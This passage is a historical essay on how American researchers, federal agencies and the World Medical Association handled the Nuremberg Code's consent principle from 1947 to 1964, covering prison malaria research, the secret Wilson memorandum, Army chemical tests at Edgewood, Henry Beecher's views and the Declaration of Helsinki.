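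By Katz's account, one senior researcher asked the interviewers why they were criticising researchers when other doctors did more dangerous things to patients, with fewer safeguards and little explanation. His point about ordinary care was fair, but a doctor choosing a treatment is at least trying to help the patient, while a researcher may also want the patient to stay in a study. Katz thought that this researcher and other interviewees had failed to separate research from treatment, and so had missed the possibility that research needed its own rules.

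Staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments told the committee that interviewees seemed to have felt a stronger duty to inform healthy people than sick ones, and that those who studied infectious diseases were the most willing to get written consent. The committee's *ACHRE Report* gives particular importance to the distinction between healthy and sick subjects. These differences suggest that the Code's Nazi origin does not fully explain why researchers were casual about consent.

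The pattern partly supports the poor-fit explanation. Researchers had treated healthy volunteers and patients differently long before 1947, and they would probably have continued to do so without the Code. Those who worked with patients thought the Code was about something else, so poor fit explains why they could ignore it in good conscience. Those who worked with volunteers thought they already complied with it. The belief that the rules were meant for barbarians, or were already in force, better explains why this group learned nothing from the Code.

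The Code's poor fit also doesn't explain some of the worst research on patients. Hospital doctors sometimes used patients, without asking them, in experiments that could not benefit them. The Code covers these experiments as plainly as those in the camps, because it makes no exception for sick subjects. Staff found patients easier to reach than healthy volunteers and perhaps less able to tell research from treatment. Some researchers also justified using patients without consent by saying they were giving them beneficial treatment at the same time.

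Ivy did not distinguish between patients and volunteers, according to Herman Wigodsky, who had worked closely under him at Northwestern University. "Research was research," Wigodsky told the interviewers. He also described Ivy's rules as largely an expression of "his personal philosophy about research", which weakens Ivy's testimony at Nuremberg. The AMA did not specify whom its shortened version of the rules protected, and ACHRE doubts that it would have approved even that version if the text had explicitly covered every kind of research on patients.

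Career pressure probably mattered as well. Many interviewees said that the growth in funding after the war had created a new kind of doctor, the medical investigator, whose success depended on research and publication as well as on care. The staff thought that these demands had sometimes conflicted and had led some doctors to experiment on patients for no therapeutic purpose. Lederer told the committee that some people claim researchers came to think anything was permissible in the search for cures, but she was not willing to say that money had made them less ethical. The evidence does not settle that question, but it does show that a growing number of doctors had a professional interest in recruiting subjects.

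### A research ward and a federal hospital

The best evidence against the general picture of neglect comes from the sociologist Renée Fox, who observed doctors on a metabolic research ward in the early 1950s and published her study in 1959. She found them highly sensitive to the ethical dilemmas of their work. According to Moreno, she described the principle behind their use of human subjects by paraphrasing the Nuremberg Code.

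Fox watched researchers at work, so her evidence does not depend on what they chose to recall decades later. It also concerns research on patients, which the Code supposedly did not fit. If doctors on one ward could follow its principles, applying them to sick people was not overwhelmingly difficult. Still, Fox observed only one ward, and the paraphrase was hers. The doctors may have had the Code in mind or reached similar principles in another way.

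The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, went further at the Clinical Center, the research hospital it opened in the early 1950s. Staff there introduced what they called group consideration of research proposals, for studies of both healthy and sick people. Under this early form of prior committee review, investigators no longer made the decision alone.

The practice did not spread. Jon Harkness, a historian on the committee's staff, told the January 1995 meeting that some outsiders recognised the Clinical Center as a leader but that its methods had little obvious connection with what researchers did elsewhere. The NIH could have required similar review at the universities and hospitals to which it gave large sums, but officials showed no interest in doing so. The United States therefore had a working system of review within a few years of the trial, but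 the NIH, the agency best placed to extend it, kept it in one hospital.

Without such a requirement, each institution could decide how much guidance to give its researchers. Meanwhile, scholars were beginning to treat research ethics as a subject in its own right. Ladimer and Newman (1963) collected legal, ethical and moral writing on it in *Clinical investigation in medicine*, for Boston University's Law-Medicine Research Institute.

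### The Green Committee and prison research

Researchers in prisons often did ask for consent, but it was disputed whether prisoners could give it freely. In 1933 doctors testing a tuberculosis vaccine at the Colorado State Prison used a form, drafted by the state's attorney general, in which each prisoner declared that he understood the risks and had volunteered freely. That year the Public Health Service also wanted federal prisoners for a study of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. Sanford Bates, the director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons, refused because he believed prisoners were in no position to consent freely. Leibbrand made the same objection at Nuremberg in 1947.

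Wartime needs made such scruples less common. In 1943, after officials had discussed at length whether it was legal, wise and ethical, researchers began infecting prisoners with gonorrhoea to test ways of preventing it. Each volunteer received $100 and a certificate of merit, and his parole board received a letter of commendation. The payment alone might have been acceptable, but the letter is harder to defend, because a prisoner could reasonably think that volunteering would get him released sooner.

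The best-known prison research of the period took place at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois, where doctors infected prisoners with malaria to test new drugs. In June 1945 *Life* magazine published photographs of prisoners taking part in malaria research in Illinois and two other states. Robert Servatius, the lawyer for the lead defendant at Nuremberg, Karl Brandt, confronted Leibbrand with the magazine in court. The comparison was a very weak defence of the camps, since the camp prisoners had not volunteered and many of them died, but the question of whether any prisoner can volunteer deserved a serious answer.

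*Nuremberg and the Issue of Wartime Experiments on US Prisoners* (Harkness, 1996) describes how Ivy encouraged Dwight Green, the governor of Illinois, to appoint a committee to evaluate prison research, and offered to chair it. Green accepted. Late in the trial, Ivy drew on the authority of the Green Committee, which had never met, to testify that research on American prisoners was ethically ideal.

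Ivy had strong reasons to give this answer. Admitting that American prison research was doubtful would have helped the defendants he had come to help convict. He was also an experienced defender of medical research and the founding secretary-treasurer of the National Society for Medical Research, which scientists had formed in 1946 to resist opponents of animal experiments. ACHRE thinks the AMA almost certainly saw him as someone who would protect American researchers' interests at the trial. These reasons do not excuse him for citing findings that the committee had not made.

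After the trial the AMA's journal published the Green Committee's report, and supporters of prison research drew on it. The committee's chairman was Andrew Ivy, the expert whose rules the judges had relied on. It was odd that his report helped their case, because those rules had called for volunteers "in the absence of coercion in any form". Both his rules and the Code's first principle are hard to reconcile with prison research. But because the report came from Ivy, a prison doctor who had read it and collected signed consent forms could sincerely believe that he was following the Code.

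Doctors in the hospital cases ignored the Code or thought it did not apply to them. Prison researchers could claim to meet its main requirement, voluntary consent, because the judges had not said whether a prisoner's agreement counts as voluntary. Ivy's committee decided that it could, and no independent body was responsible for reviewing that decision.

Research on prisoners continued until the mid-1970s, when the federal government halted it, arguing that consent cannot be truly voluntary in a coercive environment. Bates had given essentially the same reason in 1933. *The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments* (2013) describes how commentators who had once treated Stateville as a model of ethical research came to regard it as a typical case of abuse. Readers of *Life* had seen pictures of the malaria research in 1945, so this change of opinion cannot have come from learning that the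 experiments had happened.

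## Secret consent rules at the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon

While most American researchers ignored the Code or thought it was meant for other people, two federal agencies were writing their own consent rules. In 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear research and weapons, set conditions for experiments on patients. The Department of Defense adopted almost the whole Code in 1953. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) reconstructed this history from obscure and newly declassified files. It called it a "perhaps surprising finding" that top officials at both agencies had discussed such rules so early.

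After 1953 the Code was binding on the Army's researchers, so they lacked the hospital doctors' excuse that nobody with authority over them had ever required it. The Army still found ways around the rule for more than twenty years.

### Two letters from the AEC

The AEC took over the wartime atomic bomb project on 1 January 1947. Doctors working for the project had injected plutonium into hospital patients, apparently to learn how much laboratory workers could safely absorb. The doctors did not expect the injections to help the patients, and the AEC had no document showing that anyone had consented.

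In December 1946 a medical officer of the bomb project recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. An AEC declassification officer blocked the release in February 1947, warning of "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments concludes that national security was evidently not the direct reason for the secrecy. Ensign and Alcalay's *Duck and Cover(up)* quotes an AEC memo whose writer also wanted no document on human experiments released if it might turn public opinion against the agency or lead to legal action.

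In 1947 the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set out rules for future experiments in two letters to doctors at the University of California. In the first, dated 30 April, he wrote that he expected that an experiment on a patient might have a therapeutic effect. Two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient was able to understand, had been told what the treatment was and what it might do, and was willing to have it.

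The second letter, dated 5 November 1947, went to Robert Stone, a physician who later advised the government on radiation research. It allowed doctors to give a patient substances known or suspected to be harmful only if they had a reasonable hope of improving the patient's condition and the patient gave "informed consent in writing". The Nuremberg judges had not used the term "informed consent" in the principles they issued less than three months earlier. Wilson's rule was also stricter than the Code in one respect, because the Code let a well-informed patient agree to an experiment that offered them no benefit.

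All seventeen plutonium injections that predated the letters broke both conditions. This gave the AEC another reason to hide them, because it would declassify secret experiments only if they met the new standard. The public could not get the full plutonium report until 1971, although the AEC relied on it for its plutonium safety procedures.

Fear of liability explains the letters well enough without the Doctors' Trial at Nuremberg, which was still running when Wilson wrote the first one. The surviving AEC papers from 1947 mention lawsuits and bad publicity, but none mentions the trial. Moreno thinks, plausibly, that it would have been remarkable if the AEC's lawyers had not noticed it.

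Hardly anyone received the rules. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found no sign that the AEC wrote them into its research contracts or routinely sent them to researchers. It found one document suggesting that two doctors had certified a patient's consent as the April letter required. In January 1951 Leslie Redman, an information officer at the AEC's Los Alamos laboratory, had to ask headquarters for its policy on human experiments. He understood it to resemble the AMA's rules. Shields Warren, the head of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, replied in March with the conditions of the November letter. In Warren's version, the patient's closest responsible relative also had to consent in writing and could withdraw that consent at any time.

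### The argument over radiation tests

The Pentagon took up the question of human experiments because of a plan for a nuclear-powered aircraft. Its designers needed to know how much radiation a crew could take from the engine and still fly. In April 1949 the project's medical advisers recommended experiments on human volunteers. They argued that animal species differed in their reactions to the same dose, and that in hospital patients the effects of radiation were hard to separate from those of disease. Nobody had measured the doses that people received at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The advisers endorsed the AMA's three requirements of 1946 as safeguards.

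The proposal went through a series of committees, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997). The Committee on Medical Sciences, which advised the Pentagon on research, approved it in November 1949 but withdrew its approval in February 1950 after learning that the AEC's biology division disliked the idea. In May, the committee said human experiments were acceptable "if necessary", under established principles.

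The services disagreed too. The Navy firmly supported the proposal. The Army gave what the Department of Defense rightly calls a conditional endorsement, although Moreno describes it as opposed. In the passage that the Department quotes from the Army's memorandum, Archibald Alexander, an assistant secretary of the Army, wanted to continue the animal studies first. If these went well, he wanted doctors to look for one or two volunteers among cancer patients who needed intense radiation anyway, and only then consider a larger experiment. The Air Force's surgeon general did not support the proposal and thought the AEC should be responsible for any such research, since radiation threatened civilians as well as soldiers.

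In November 1950, when someone proposed using "prisoner volunteers", Shields Warren objected on moral grounds that Americans had only recently "got through trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". The comparison was unfair to anyone who meant to ask for consent, but it shows that the trial influenced at least one powerful official. According to Deseret News' *1950 memo said n experiments were nazi like* (1993), Joseph Hamilton, a leading radiation biologist who worked for the AEC, wrote to Warren that year, warning that the experiments might have "a little of the Buchenwald touch" and would expose officials to criticism.

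On 10 November 1950 an Army general, James Cooney, proposed testing low doses of radiation on 200 military volunteers. The AEC's advisory board concluded that animal experiments and data from patients would be enough. By the end of the year the AEC and the Pentagon had agreed not to go ahead with human experiments or a detailed policy on them.

The Air Force still wanted the data. From 1951 it paid a cancer hospital in Houston to record the symptoms and mental performance of patients receiving radiation, but it did not pay for the radiation itself. According to its project description, designed experiments would have been the most direct method, but "top military authority" had forbidden them. Observing patients during treatment they needed was far less objectionable than irradiating healthy people, but the arrangement also shows that researchers under pressure will look for work just outside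 a ban.

### Stephen Jackson and the Wilson memorandum

The debate revived in 1952, mainly because officials suspected that the Soviet Union was making progress in chemical and biological weapons. In October, Stephen Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, advised the Armed Forces Medical Policy Council to adopt the Nuremberg principles in full because they "already had international juridical sanction".

This was a generous reading of the judgment, because the legal force of the principles was doubtful. But it gave the Pentagon a reason to adopt all of the Code's principles instead of choosing among safeguards. The AMA's three requirements, which earlier advisers had favoured, would have been much less demanding. A lawyer for the armed forces was treating the Code as binding on Americans at a time when most American doctors saw it as a code for Nazis.

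Anna Rosenberg, the assistant secretary of defense for manpower, proposed that each subject consent in writing before at least one witness. Jackson added a ban on using prisoners of war. His first draft also allowed researchers to use convicts if they met the required conditions, but he removed that clause in December.

Officials called the policy controversial and held it back during the change of president, because the next secretary of defense would have to carry it out. The new secretary was Charles Wilson, a former head of General Motors, not the Carroll Wilson who had written the AEC letters. On 26 February 1953, within weeks of taking office, he signed the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research*, now known as the Wilson memorandum.

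The memorandum repeated the ten principles almost word for word, but left out the fifth's possible exception for potentially deadly experiments in which the doctors also served as subjects. It included Rosenberg's and Jackson's additions and also required researchers to use as few volunteers as possible. The secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve each experiment and its leader in writing, and inform the secretary of defense. On paper, this prior approval was an improvement on the Code.

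Wilson's memorandum was narrower than the Code, covering only research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. Its opening paragraph described human subjects as the only feasible means of realistically testing defences against these weapons, and a later paragraph authorised the three services to experiment on people within the limits he had set. Officials who wanted the research to go ahead therefore had reason to welcome the memorandum, whatever they thought of its conditions.

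### The Top Secret stamp

Officials classified the memorandum Top Secret, as they did other papers on weapons of mass destruction. It went to the three service secretaries, with copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Research and Development Board. The next day an administrator at the board asked to copy it for five committees that dealt directly with human experiments, but the secretary of defense's office refused. The memorandum remained Top Secret until 22 August 1975.

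In the report's terms, the Pentagon had adopted the rule as binding before most of the people it bound could know of it. How far it then spread depended on each service, and the records of the Department of Defense and ACHRE show large differences:

| Service | Rules before 1953 | Spread of the memorandum | Later rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | A regulation on "volunteers" from the 1920s | Known to laboratory researchers by May 1953; Army directive in June | General regulation in 1962, but none for clinical research until 1973 |
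| Navy | "Informed volunteers" required for a study in 1932; secretary's approval for research on service personnel from 1943 | No record of it below the secretary of the Navy | Written consent in 1967 |
| Air Force | Researchers had to justify a study, but not to obtain consent | Sent to senior offices in March 1953; no record of it further down | Consent in 1958, written consent in 1965 |

Atomic warfare was one of the three subjects the memorandum covered, but there is no sign that anyone formally sent it to the joint military organisation for atomic weapons. Staff there knew by November 1953 that a policy on human subjects existed, and someone may have passed the memorandum on even though no record of it has been found.

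Secrecy explains much less about the Army. In May 1953 the secretary of the Army, Robert Stevens, approved a draft policy based on the memorandum and asked whether its classification could be lowered. The implementing directive followed in June, and ACHRE describes it as unclassified. In 1954 the Army's surgeon general extended the policy to all research with human volunteers, though for outside contractors it was only a "nonmandatory guide". The Army put the Code into some research contracts in the early 1960s.

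Contractors were an important omission. Harold Blauer died on 8 January 1953, seven weeks before Wilson signed the memorandum, after researchers at the New York State Psychiatric Institute injected him with a synthetic relative of the hallucinogen mescaline. According to a Senate committee's account, reproduced by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the researchers were working under a contract with the Army Chemical Corps. A rule that bound the Army's own laboratories but only advised its contractors would not clearly have covered Blauer.

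### Deciding what needed approval

The best evidence on whether the Army followed its rule comes from James Taylor and William Johnson, two investigators in its own Inspector General's office, who reported in 1975 on chemical research since about 1950. They had access to the Army's files and no obvious motive to make the Army look worse than it was. The Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993) summarises their findings.

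Attempts to narrow the rule began within weeks. In March 1953, participants at a meeting at Edgewood Arsenal, the Army's centre for chemical warfare research in Maryland, suggested that "nonhazardous" tests should not need approval. One example was sending men in gas masks through chambers filled with concentrated mustard gas, which is harmless only if every mask works. Another proposal, which failed, would have limited the rule to biological weapons, exempting all chemical tests.

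The directive of June 1953 required the secretary of the Army to approve every project but did not specify which kinds of experiment it covered. Taylor and Johnson called this a "loophole" that allowed "selective compliance". In August the Army submitted seven projects for approval. Five concerned nerve agents, one the choking gas phosgene, and one blistering and other agents.

The Army did not submit Operation Top Hat for review. This was a test at Fort McClellan in Alabama of ways to decontaminate people exposed to biological agents, mustard gas and nerve gas. The participants, members of the Chemical Corps, had not volunteered and had not been told what the test involved. The Army called the test a "local field exercise" and said taking part fell within the men's "line of duty".

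Soldiers have to train for dangerous conditions, and no army could ask for written consent before every exercise. But training teaches a method that already exists, and the purpose at Fort McClellan was to find out which methods worked. The memorandum's wording may have made the evasion easier. Because it governed the use of "human volunteers", an official could argue that it did not apply to men who had been ordered to take part. That reading would have left the soldiers who most needed protection without any. In its 1994 interim report, ACHRE listed the meaning of "volunteers" in a military setting among the questions it still had to answer.

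Officials often gave little scrutiny to the projects that were submitted for approval. Researchers asked for permission to test a whole class of drugs instead of a particular drug at a particular dose. Officials approved "Retention of Nerve Gas in the Human Respiratory Tract" after a cursory examination, although the proposal did not name the nerve agents. The Code requires someone to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and nobody could have done so without knowing the agent or the dose.

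From 1955 researchers at Edgewood also tested psychochemicals, drugs that alter the mind. The Military Health System's *Edgewood Arsenal Chemical Agent Exposure Studies* (2015) describes twenty years of classified studies there on psychochemicals, nerve agents, antidotes, irritants and blistering agents. In 1957 the Army began testing stronger nerve agents without seeking new approval, on the grounds that the work extended projects approved years before. In 1959 the secretary of the Army, Wilber Brucker, gave blanket approval to all projects with "non-lethal incapacitating agents", so the secretary no longer had to review individual experiments with these drugs.

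Taylor and Johnson put most of the blame on secrecy, which they thought surrounded the projects, the programme and even the guidelines, so that people could be unaware of the guidelines or deliberately ignore them. Secrecy did keep journalists and most of Congress from asking questions. But the people who called an experiment an exercise, or a new nerve agent an extension of old work, evidently knew there was an approval rule to avoid. They could have made the same excuses under a public directive that left the same terms undefined.

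Moreno instead emphasises professional culture, arguing that medical researchers thought the conditions imposed by lawyers and administrators were irrelevant or unrealistic. This explains the weak response to the AEC letters, which concerned sick patients, but it fits Edgewood less well. Moreno notes that by the early 1950s the subjects of radiation experiments were mainly healthy volunteers, for whom researchers accepted consent more readily. The blanket approval of 1959 also came from the secretary of the Army, whom the memorandum required to examine each proposal.

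### Review inside the chain of command

The secretary who approved the Army's experiments also headed the organisation that wanted the results. Researchers and their superiors decided which projects to submit to the secretary, and the memorandum made each service responsible for its own compliance. Nobody outside the Pentagon had the right to inspect the projects, and deceived subjects had no one independent to complain to.

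The AEC showed that prior review could work better when the reviewer controlled something researchers needed. Hospitals and universities depended on it for radioisotopes, the radioactive materials used in many medical studies. To get them for use on people, an institution had to set up a committee of at least three doctors or researchers with relevant expertise, and an AEC subcommittee also reviewed the applications. ACHRE found that institutions widely followed these procedures, though it could not check every institution. The procedures were meant to control physical risk, and the AEC did not use them to enforce consent. No similar system covered experiments with X-rays or other external radiation, which researchers could conduct without AEC materials.

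The U.S. Army did not reform its own review of research on volunteers until 1974, when *Use of Volunteers as Subjects of Research* moved final approval from the chief of research and development to the surgeon general, who was not in charge of the research programme. The change did not apply to studies of nuclear and chemical weapons.

Public disclosure stopped the chemical tests the following year. A presidential commission on the CIA, led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, revealed that a civilian Army employee, soon identified as Frank Olson, had killed himself several days after receiving LSD. The Army acknowledged to Congress that the revelation had helped prompt interest in its own drug tests. On 21 July 1975 the acting secretary of the Army, Norman Augustine, ordered the Inspector General's inquiry, and that year he suspended all the Army's chemical research on volunteers.

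A month after Augustine ordered the inquiry, the Pentagon declassified the Wilson memorandum, which it had kept from the public for 22 years, and began using it to reassure them. By 8 September the Army's surgeon general was telling the House of Representatives that the memorandum was the basic Department of Defense policy on medical experiments and was based on the Code.

Former subjects had little success in court. In *United States v. Stanley*, decided in 1987, an Army sergeant tried to sue the government for using him in an illegal drug experiment. The Supreme Court ruled against him under the Feres doctrine, which prevents members of the armed forces from suing the government over injuries "incident to service". According to Moreno, writing ten years later, it was the only Supreme Court case in which any justice had commented on the Code, and only dissenters, including Justice William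 Brennan, had done so.

Stanley lost because he was a soldier, and the ruling did not depend on whether the experiment had met the Code's standard of consent. Military status had also outweighed lack of consent for the men at Fort McClellan. The legal scholar George Annas, whose survey Moreno cites, found that American courts generally put national security ahead of the Code in other cases about Cold War experiments too.

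## Harvard's objection and the Declaration of Helsinki

By the end of the 1950s some American researchers had stopped ignoring the Code and were trying to rewrite it. In May 1959 the National Society for Medical Research, which Andrew Ivy had helped to found, held a conference on medicine and the law at the University of Chicago. Moreno reports two recommendations from the society's Committee on the Re-Evaluation of the Nuremberg Experimental Principles. One would have let a third party give permission for people who could not consent for themselves, and the other would have accepted consent that was "either explicit or reasonably presumed".

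Permission from third parties would have filled an obvious gap in the Code, but presumed consent would have undone its first principle. A doctor who may presume consent does not have to speak to the subject, and is usually the one who wants the experiment. Albert Neisser could have used presumed consent to defend his serum injections of 1892, because he believed he could easily have talked the women into agreeing.

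The committee's proposals were not binding. But researchers who thought the Code was meant only for Nazis would have had no reason to revise it, so at least some of the profession's leaders now expected it to affect them.

### The Army's contract clause

In 1961 Harvard Medical School's administrators noticed a new clause in the school's Army research contracts. The clause essentially restated the Nuremberg Code and required contractors to follow it. Previously, the Army had only recommended its consent policy to contractors.

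Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, wrote that the Code was a response to Nazi atrocities and was "not necessarily pertinent to or adequate for the conduct of medical research" in the United States. He also questioned whether sick people could understand complex information about an experiment.

Gardella's point about the Nazis was the usual excuse, but his doubt about sick people is more serious. The Code requires subjects to understand what they are agreeing to, and a frightened patient with a high fever may not be able to. Taken literally, the Army's clause would have excluded such patients even from research that might help them. But researchers also have reason to be more careful about experimenting on patients who cannot follow an explanation, and Gardella's argument does not justify failing to seek consent from the many who can.

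In 1962 Gardella took the matter to the school's administrative board. One of its members, the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, agreed to draft a statement of Harvard's own principles for research on people. Beecher and his colleagues soon persuaded the Army to let them use these principles in their contracts instead of the Code.

Moreno does not explain why the Army gave way. The Army had treated the rule as only advice to contractors for seven years, so it may not have felt strongly about the new clause. The Army controlled something researchers needed, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its radioisotopes, but it dropped the condition when a prestigious school objected.

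### Beecher's views on consent

Beecher was an unusual choice to write a substitute for the Code. He had held Harvard's chair in anaesthesia, the first endowed chair in the field, since 1941. He had also done secret research of the kind the Army's clause would have forbidden. According to Harvard Magazine, he began working with American intelligence agencies in 1951 to find a "truth serum" for interrogations. The Army surgeon general's office paid for the work, and Beecher tested dangerous drugs, mainly mescaline and LSD, on people who did not know what they were taking.

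Nobody has established who those people were, but Beecher had clear warning that the work was wrong. The Army's chief surgeon in Europe told him that medical research for mind control violated the Nuremberg Code. In 1952 Beecher wrote to a Navy colleague that he was "much concerned about some moral problems growing out of human experimentation" and had discussed them with the dean of Harvard Divinity School. He later published two papers on LSD with colleagues, in 1955 and 1956.

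By the late 1950s he had changed his mind about how researchers should treat their subjects. His first major article on research ethics appeared in the AMA's journal in 1959 and reprinted the Code in full, but it attracted little attention. In a 1965 lecture he admitted that work in his own laboratory "could have been criticized" in earlier years, though he did not mention the intelligence agencies.

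According to Harkness, Lederer and Wikler in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, Beecher came to think that researchers should try to obtain consent, but he doubted that they could ever get it "in any fully informed sense". He thought the best protection for a subject was an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator, and for the same reason he did not favour review committees. ACHRE notes that in 1965 he criticised the Code for naively assuming that consent is easy to obtain.

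Beecher was right that a signature proves little. A patient who trusts a doctor may agree without understanding the risks, and a researcher who has a signed form may feel free to stop worrying about them. Consent alone would not have protected the prisoners who signed forms hoping for early release.

Beecher wanted to rely more on the investigator and less on the subject than the Code did. The weakness in this position is that conscientious investigators can do serious wrong, as his own career shows. In 1952 he was well informed and his conscience troubled him, but he continued the research. A rule requiring him to tell his subjects what they were taking, or a committee with the power to refuse permission, might have stopped him. The Code's judges had also left compliance to the investigator's conscience, but they gave the subject the power to say no.

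### The World Medical Association's drafts

While Harvard was negotiating with the Army, the World Medical Association (WMA) was writing its own rules. National medical associations had formed the WMA in 1947, the year of the judgment. One of its early problems was how to readmit German doctors to the profession (Baker, 2021, *How Should Students Learn About Contemporary Implications of Health Professionals’ Roles*). The WMA required them to swear a modern version of the Hippocratic oath, the 1948 Declaration of Geneva, in which doctors promised to put their patients' health first, but the oath did not cover experiments.

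The World Medical Association began work on research rules in 1953, when its ethics committee received a first proposal. Its *Principles for Those in Research and Experimentation* (1954) was short and loosely written, and one of its five points mostly concerned premature press reports of medical discoveries. For healthy subjects, it gave more weight to the researcher's responsibility than to the subject's willingness. For the sick, it allowed a daring operation or treatment in "individual and desperate cases" with the approval of the patient or the next of kin, and left the decision to the doctor's conscience.

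The last of the five points was stricter. Doctors had to tell every subject about the nature of the experiment, the reason for it and the risk. If a patient was not legally responsible, a person who was legally responsible for them had to consent. In both cases the consent had to be in writing. Wiesing (2014), in *The Declaration of Helsinki*, says that informed consent was not an absolute condition in this document, because a representative could give it for someone else. That is correct, but the document let a doctor go ahead without anyone's consent only under the clause on desperate cases.

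The ethics committee presented the first draft of a fuller declaration in 1961, and the *British Medical Journal* published a draft in October 1962. The delegates argued most about research on prisoners and children. They left out a proposed article on astronauts and were still making corrections the day before the vote.

According to the American College of Surgeons (2022), American researchers spoke out against mandatory informed consent at the World Medical Association's meeting in Helsinki, as they had in the United States Senate two years earlier.

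In June 1964 the delegates adopted the Declaration of Helsinki without a dissenting vote. The final draft was in French, and the English version in the *British Medical Journal*, the World Medical Association's *Human Experimentation* (1964), is a translation. It required the subject of non-therapeutic research to be "fully informed" before consenting. A reprint, the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1967), omits "fully". This may be a copying error, but the dropped word is the one Beecher thought unrealistic.

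### The Code and the Declaration compared

The delegates built the Declaration around a distinction the Nuremberg judges had left out, between research combined with treatment and non-therapeutic research. Each kind has its own part, and a set of basic principles applies to both.

| Matter | Nuremberg Code, 1947 | Declaration of Helsinki, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to non-therapeutic research | "Absolutely essential" | Required |
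| Consent to research combined with treatment | No separate rule | "If at all possible, consistent with patient psychology" |
| People who cannot consent | No provision | A legal guardian may consent |
| Written consent | No provision | As a rule, for non-therapeutic research |
| Leaving the experiment | When the subject reaches a state in which going on seems impossible | At any time, for non-therapeutic research |
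| Limit on risk | The humanitarian importance of the problem | The importance of the objective |
| Experiments likely to kill or disable | Forbidden, with one possible exception | No specific ban |
| Results that no other method could supply | Required | No provision |
| Independent review | No provision | No provision |

In some ways the Declaration protected healthy volunteers better than the Code did. Subjects could withdraw simply because they had changed their minds, which the Code did not clearly allow. Researchers also had to take particular care with anyone who depended on them, such as a student or an employee. They remained responsible if something went wrong, even if the subject had consented.

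Patients had less protection, because their doctor "should obtain" consent after a full explanation only if this was possible and suited the patient's psychology. The Declaration did not define what suited a patient's psychology or require a second opinion. A doctor could therefore decide that a patient was too anxious to hear about an experiment and go ahead without asking. This gave doctors much the same "therapeutic privilege" in research that many already claimed in ordinary care.

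Weindling makes the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki look stronger than it was. He presents informed consent as its key idea and quotes a paragraph that requires each subject to be told about a study's aims, methods, benefits and hazards, and that they are free to withdraw. That paragraph was added in a later revision.

The Declaration's rules on guardians were unclear. In research combined with treatment, a guardian could consent for a patient who was physically unable to, such as one who was unconscious. If the patient was legally incapable, the doctor needed the guardian's consent as well as the patient's. For non-therapeutic research, one clause allowed a guardian to consent for someone legally incompetent, but the next required the subject to be in a mental, physical and legal state to "exercise fully his power of choice". No young child could meet that requirement so, read strictly, the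 second clause ruled out research that the first allowed with a guardian's consent.

Wiesing says that the Declaration regulated research on children and prisoners instead of banning it, but neither group appears in the text. The rules on guardians covered children. The general clauses on dependent relationships and freedom of choice were, at most, all that covered prisoners. After years of argument, the delegates had reached agreement partly by not naming the hardest cases. A prison doctor in 1964 still had no clear answer to the question Leibbrand had raised at Nuremberg, whether a prisoner can volunteer.

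Both documents left the judgment of risk to the people doing the research. The Code required the scientist in charge to stop if the experiment was likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. The Declaration required researchers to weigh risks against benefits beforehand, and said they should stop a non-therapeutic study if they judged that it might harm the subject. This lower threshold for stopping was an improvement, but the Declaration also let a doctor treating a patient try any new measure that "in his judgment" offered hope of saving life, restoring health or relieving suffering. The WMA did not add review by an independent committee until 1975.

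### Did the Declaration weaken the Code?

Those who hold this view can point to who wrote the Declaration. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that some physicians distanced themselves from the Code because judges had written it and because they did not want to be associated with the Nazi doctors. The WMA then produced a text in which doctors decided when other doctors could skip consent. The 1959 committee and Harvard had wanted to loosen the consent requirement, and American researchers lobbied against it at Helsinki. Without the requirement, all of them would have had less to explain to research subjects.

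Earlier documents strengthen this case. The WMA's 1954 principles had required written consent from every subject or from someone responsible for them. The German guidelines of 1931 had also required consent for new treatments, except in emergencies. Both documents allowed research on sick patients without letting a doctor decide that a conscious, competent adult was better off not knowing. The exception for patient psychology was therefore a choice, since research on the sick could have gone on without it.

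Baker gives the best reason for thinking that the Declaration improved on the Code. The Nuremberg judges forgot about people who cannot consent, and so accidentally prohibited testing treatments on sick children and unconscious patients. A doctor who strictly obeyed the Code could not have tested a treatment for childhood leukaemia on a child who had it.

Wiesing adds that refusing to do research also harms people. If doctors never test a treatment, they must either withhold it or give it to future patients without knowing whether it works. Any usable rule has to accept some risk to present patients for the sake of later ones. He argues that the Declaration lasted because it was realistic about this.

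This is a good argument for research and for consent by guardians, but it does not justify withholding information from competent patients. The Nuremberg judges could have kept Leo Alexander's clause on guardians, and added one for children, without weakening the first principle. Wiesing also suggests that a document which some people find too permissive and others too restrictive may well be a balanced compromise, but this is weak reasoning because critics on one side may be right. He was speaking at the association's celebration of the Declaration's fiftieth anniversary, where he had little reason to dwell on its faults.

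A better defence of the exception is that a rule telling doctors to seek consent whenever possible was still progress, because many did not seek it even for ordinary treatment. The rule came from their own profession and expressly mentioned sick patients, so nobody could dismiss it as a rule for concentration camps. An absolute requirement might not have passed, and certainly not unanimously.

The Declaration was thus weaker than the Code as a statement of patients' rights but easier for doctors to accept. Beecher preferred it for this reason, calling it "a more broadly useful instrument" than the Code, which he described as a "rigid set of legalistic demands".

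According to Moreno, people first saw the consent principle as applying to prisoners and the oppressed, then to all healthy subjects, then to sick people who would not benefit from an experiment, and last to sick people who might. In the 1964 Declaration, the WMA's delegates firmly accepted the principle for everyone except that last group. Moreno attributes this sequence to a growth in moral perception, aided by later scandals.

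### Endorsement without a scandal

No particular scandal or disclosure prompted the Declaration. Drafting began in 1953 and took eleven years, through committees and annual meetings. In 1962 the British physician Maurice Pappworth warned in the press about clinical experiments, but a full draft already existed by then. Wiesing mentions that Nazi crimes and other research scandals threatened public trust in doctors, but he names no particular event that made the association act, and says that the profession "has not been forced to do so".

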